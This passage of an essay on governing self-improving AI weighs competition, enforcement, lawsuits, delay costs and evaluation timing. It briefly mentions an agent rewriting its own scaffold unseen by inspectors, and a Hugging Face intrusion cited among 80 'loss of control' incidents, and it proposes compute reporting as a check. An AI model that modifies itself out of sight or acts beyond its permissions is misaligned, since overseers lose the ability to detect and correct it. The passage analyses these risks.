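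Competition is the hardest objection to meet. Suppose each version is 2% better than the last. A company that completed 26 versions in a year would have improved its system by 67%, while one that stopped for reviews and completed six or seven would have improved its system by about 14%. If the second company fell that far behind, its reviews would no longer protect anyone from the most capable systems. The companies may then face the Prisoner's Dilemma in Conitzer's game. They could get out of it with an enforceable agreement, but not with a promise by one company.

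Enforcement is difficult because much of the work happens out of sight. An aircraft regulator can inspect a finished design before anyone sells it, whereas a self-improving system may go through dozens of versions that the laboratory never releases. An inspector could probably notice a large training run, but might miss an agent rewriting its own scaffold. Regular reports of how much computing AI systems direct would help. If a laboratory claimed to have paused for a review and those figures didn't fall, an inspector would know to ask why.

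Courts usually act after the damage is done. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The threat of such lawsuits may make companies more careful, but it doesn't establish whether the version they are about to build is safe.

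Slowing down also delays whatever good the next models would do. A year at a quarter of the former pace puts off later progress by nine months, and Anthropic expects AI that can build itself to bring enormous benefits in science and healthcare. The delay would harm patients who need treatments that better AI would have found sooner. But people could keep using existing models during a pause, and Anthropic expects those to change the world substantially even without further improvement. In its first weeks, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities, and fixing them is now the bottleneck. A better model might find more, but people wouldn't be any safer until someone installed the patches.

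NDTV reports that companies have presented outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down. That is possible if a review takes less time than an improvement cycle, or if its findings aren't needed before the next cycle begins. If a cycle takes two weeks and a review takes six, the company has to decide whether to proceed with version 5 before evaluators have finished checking version 2.
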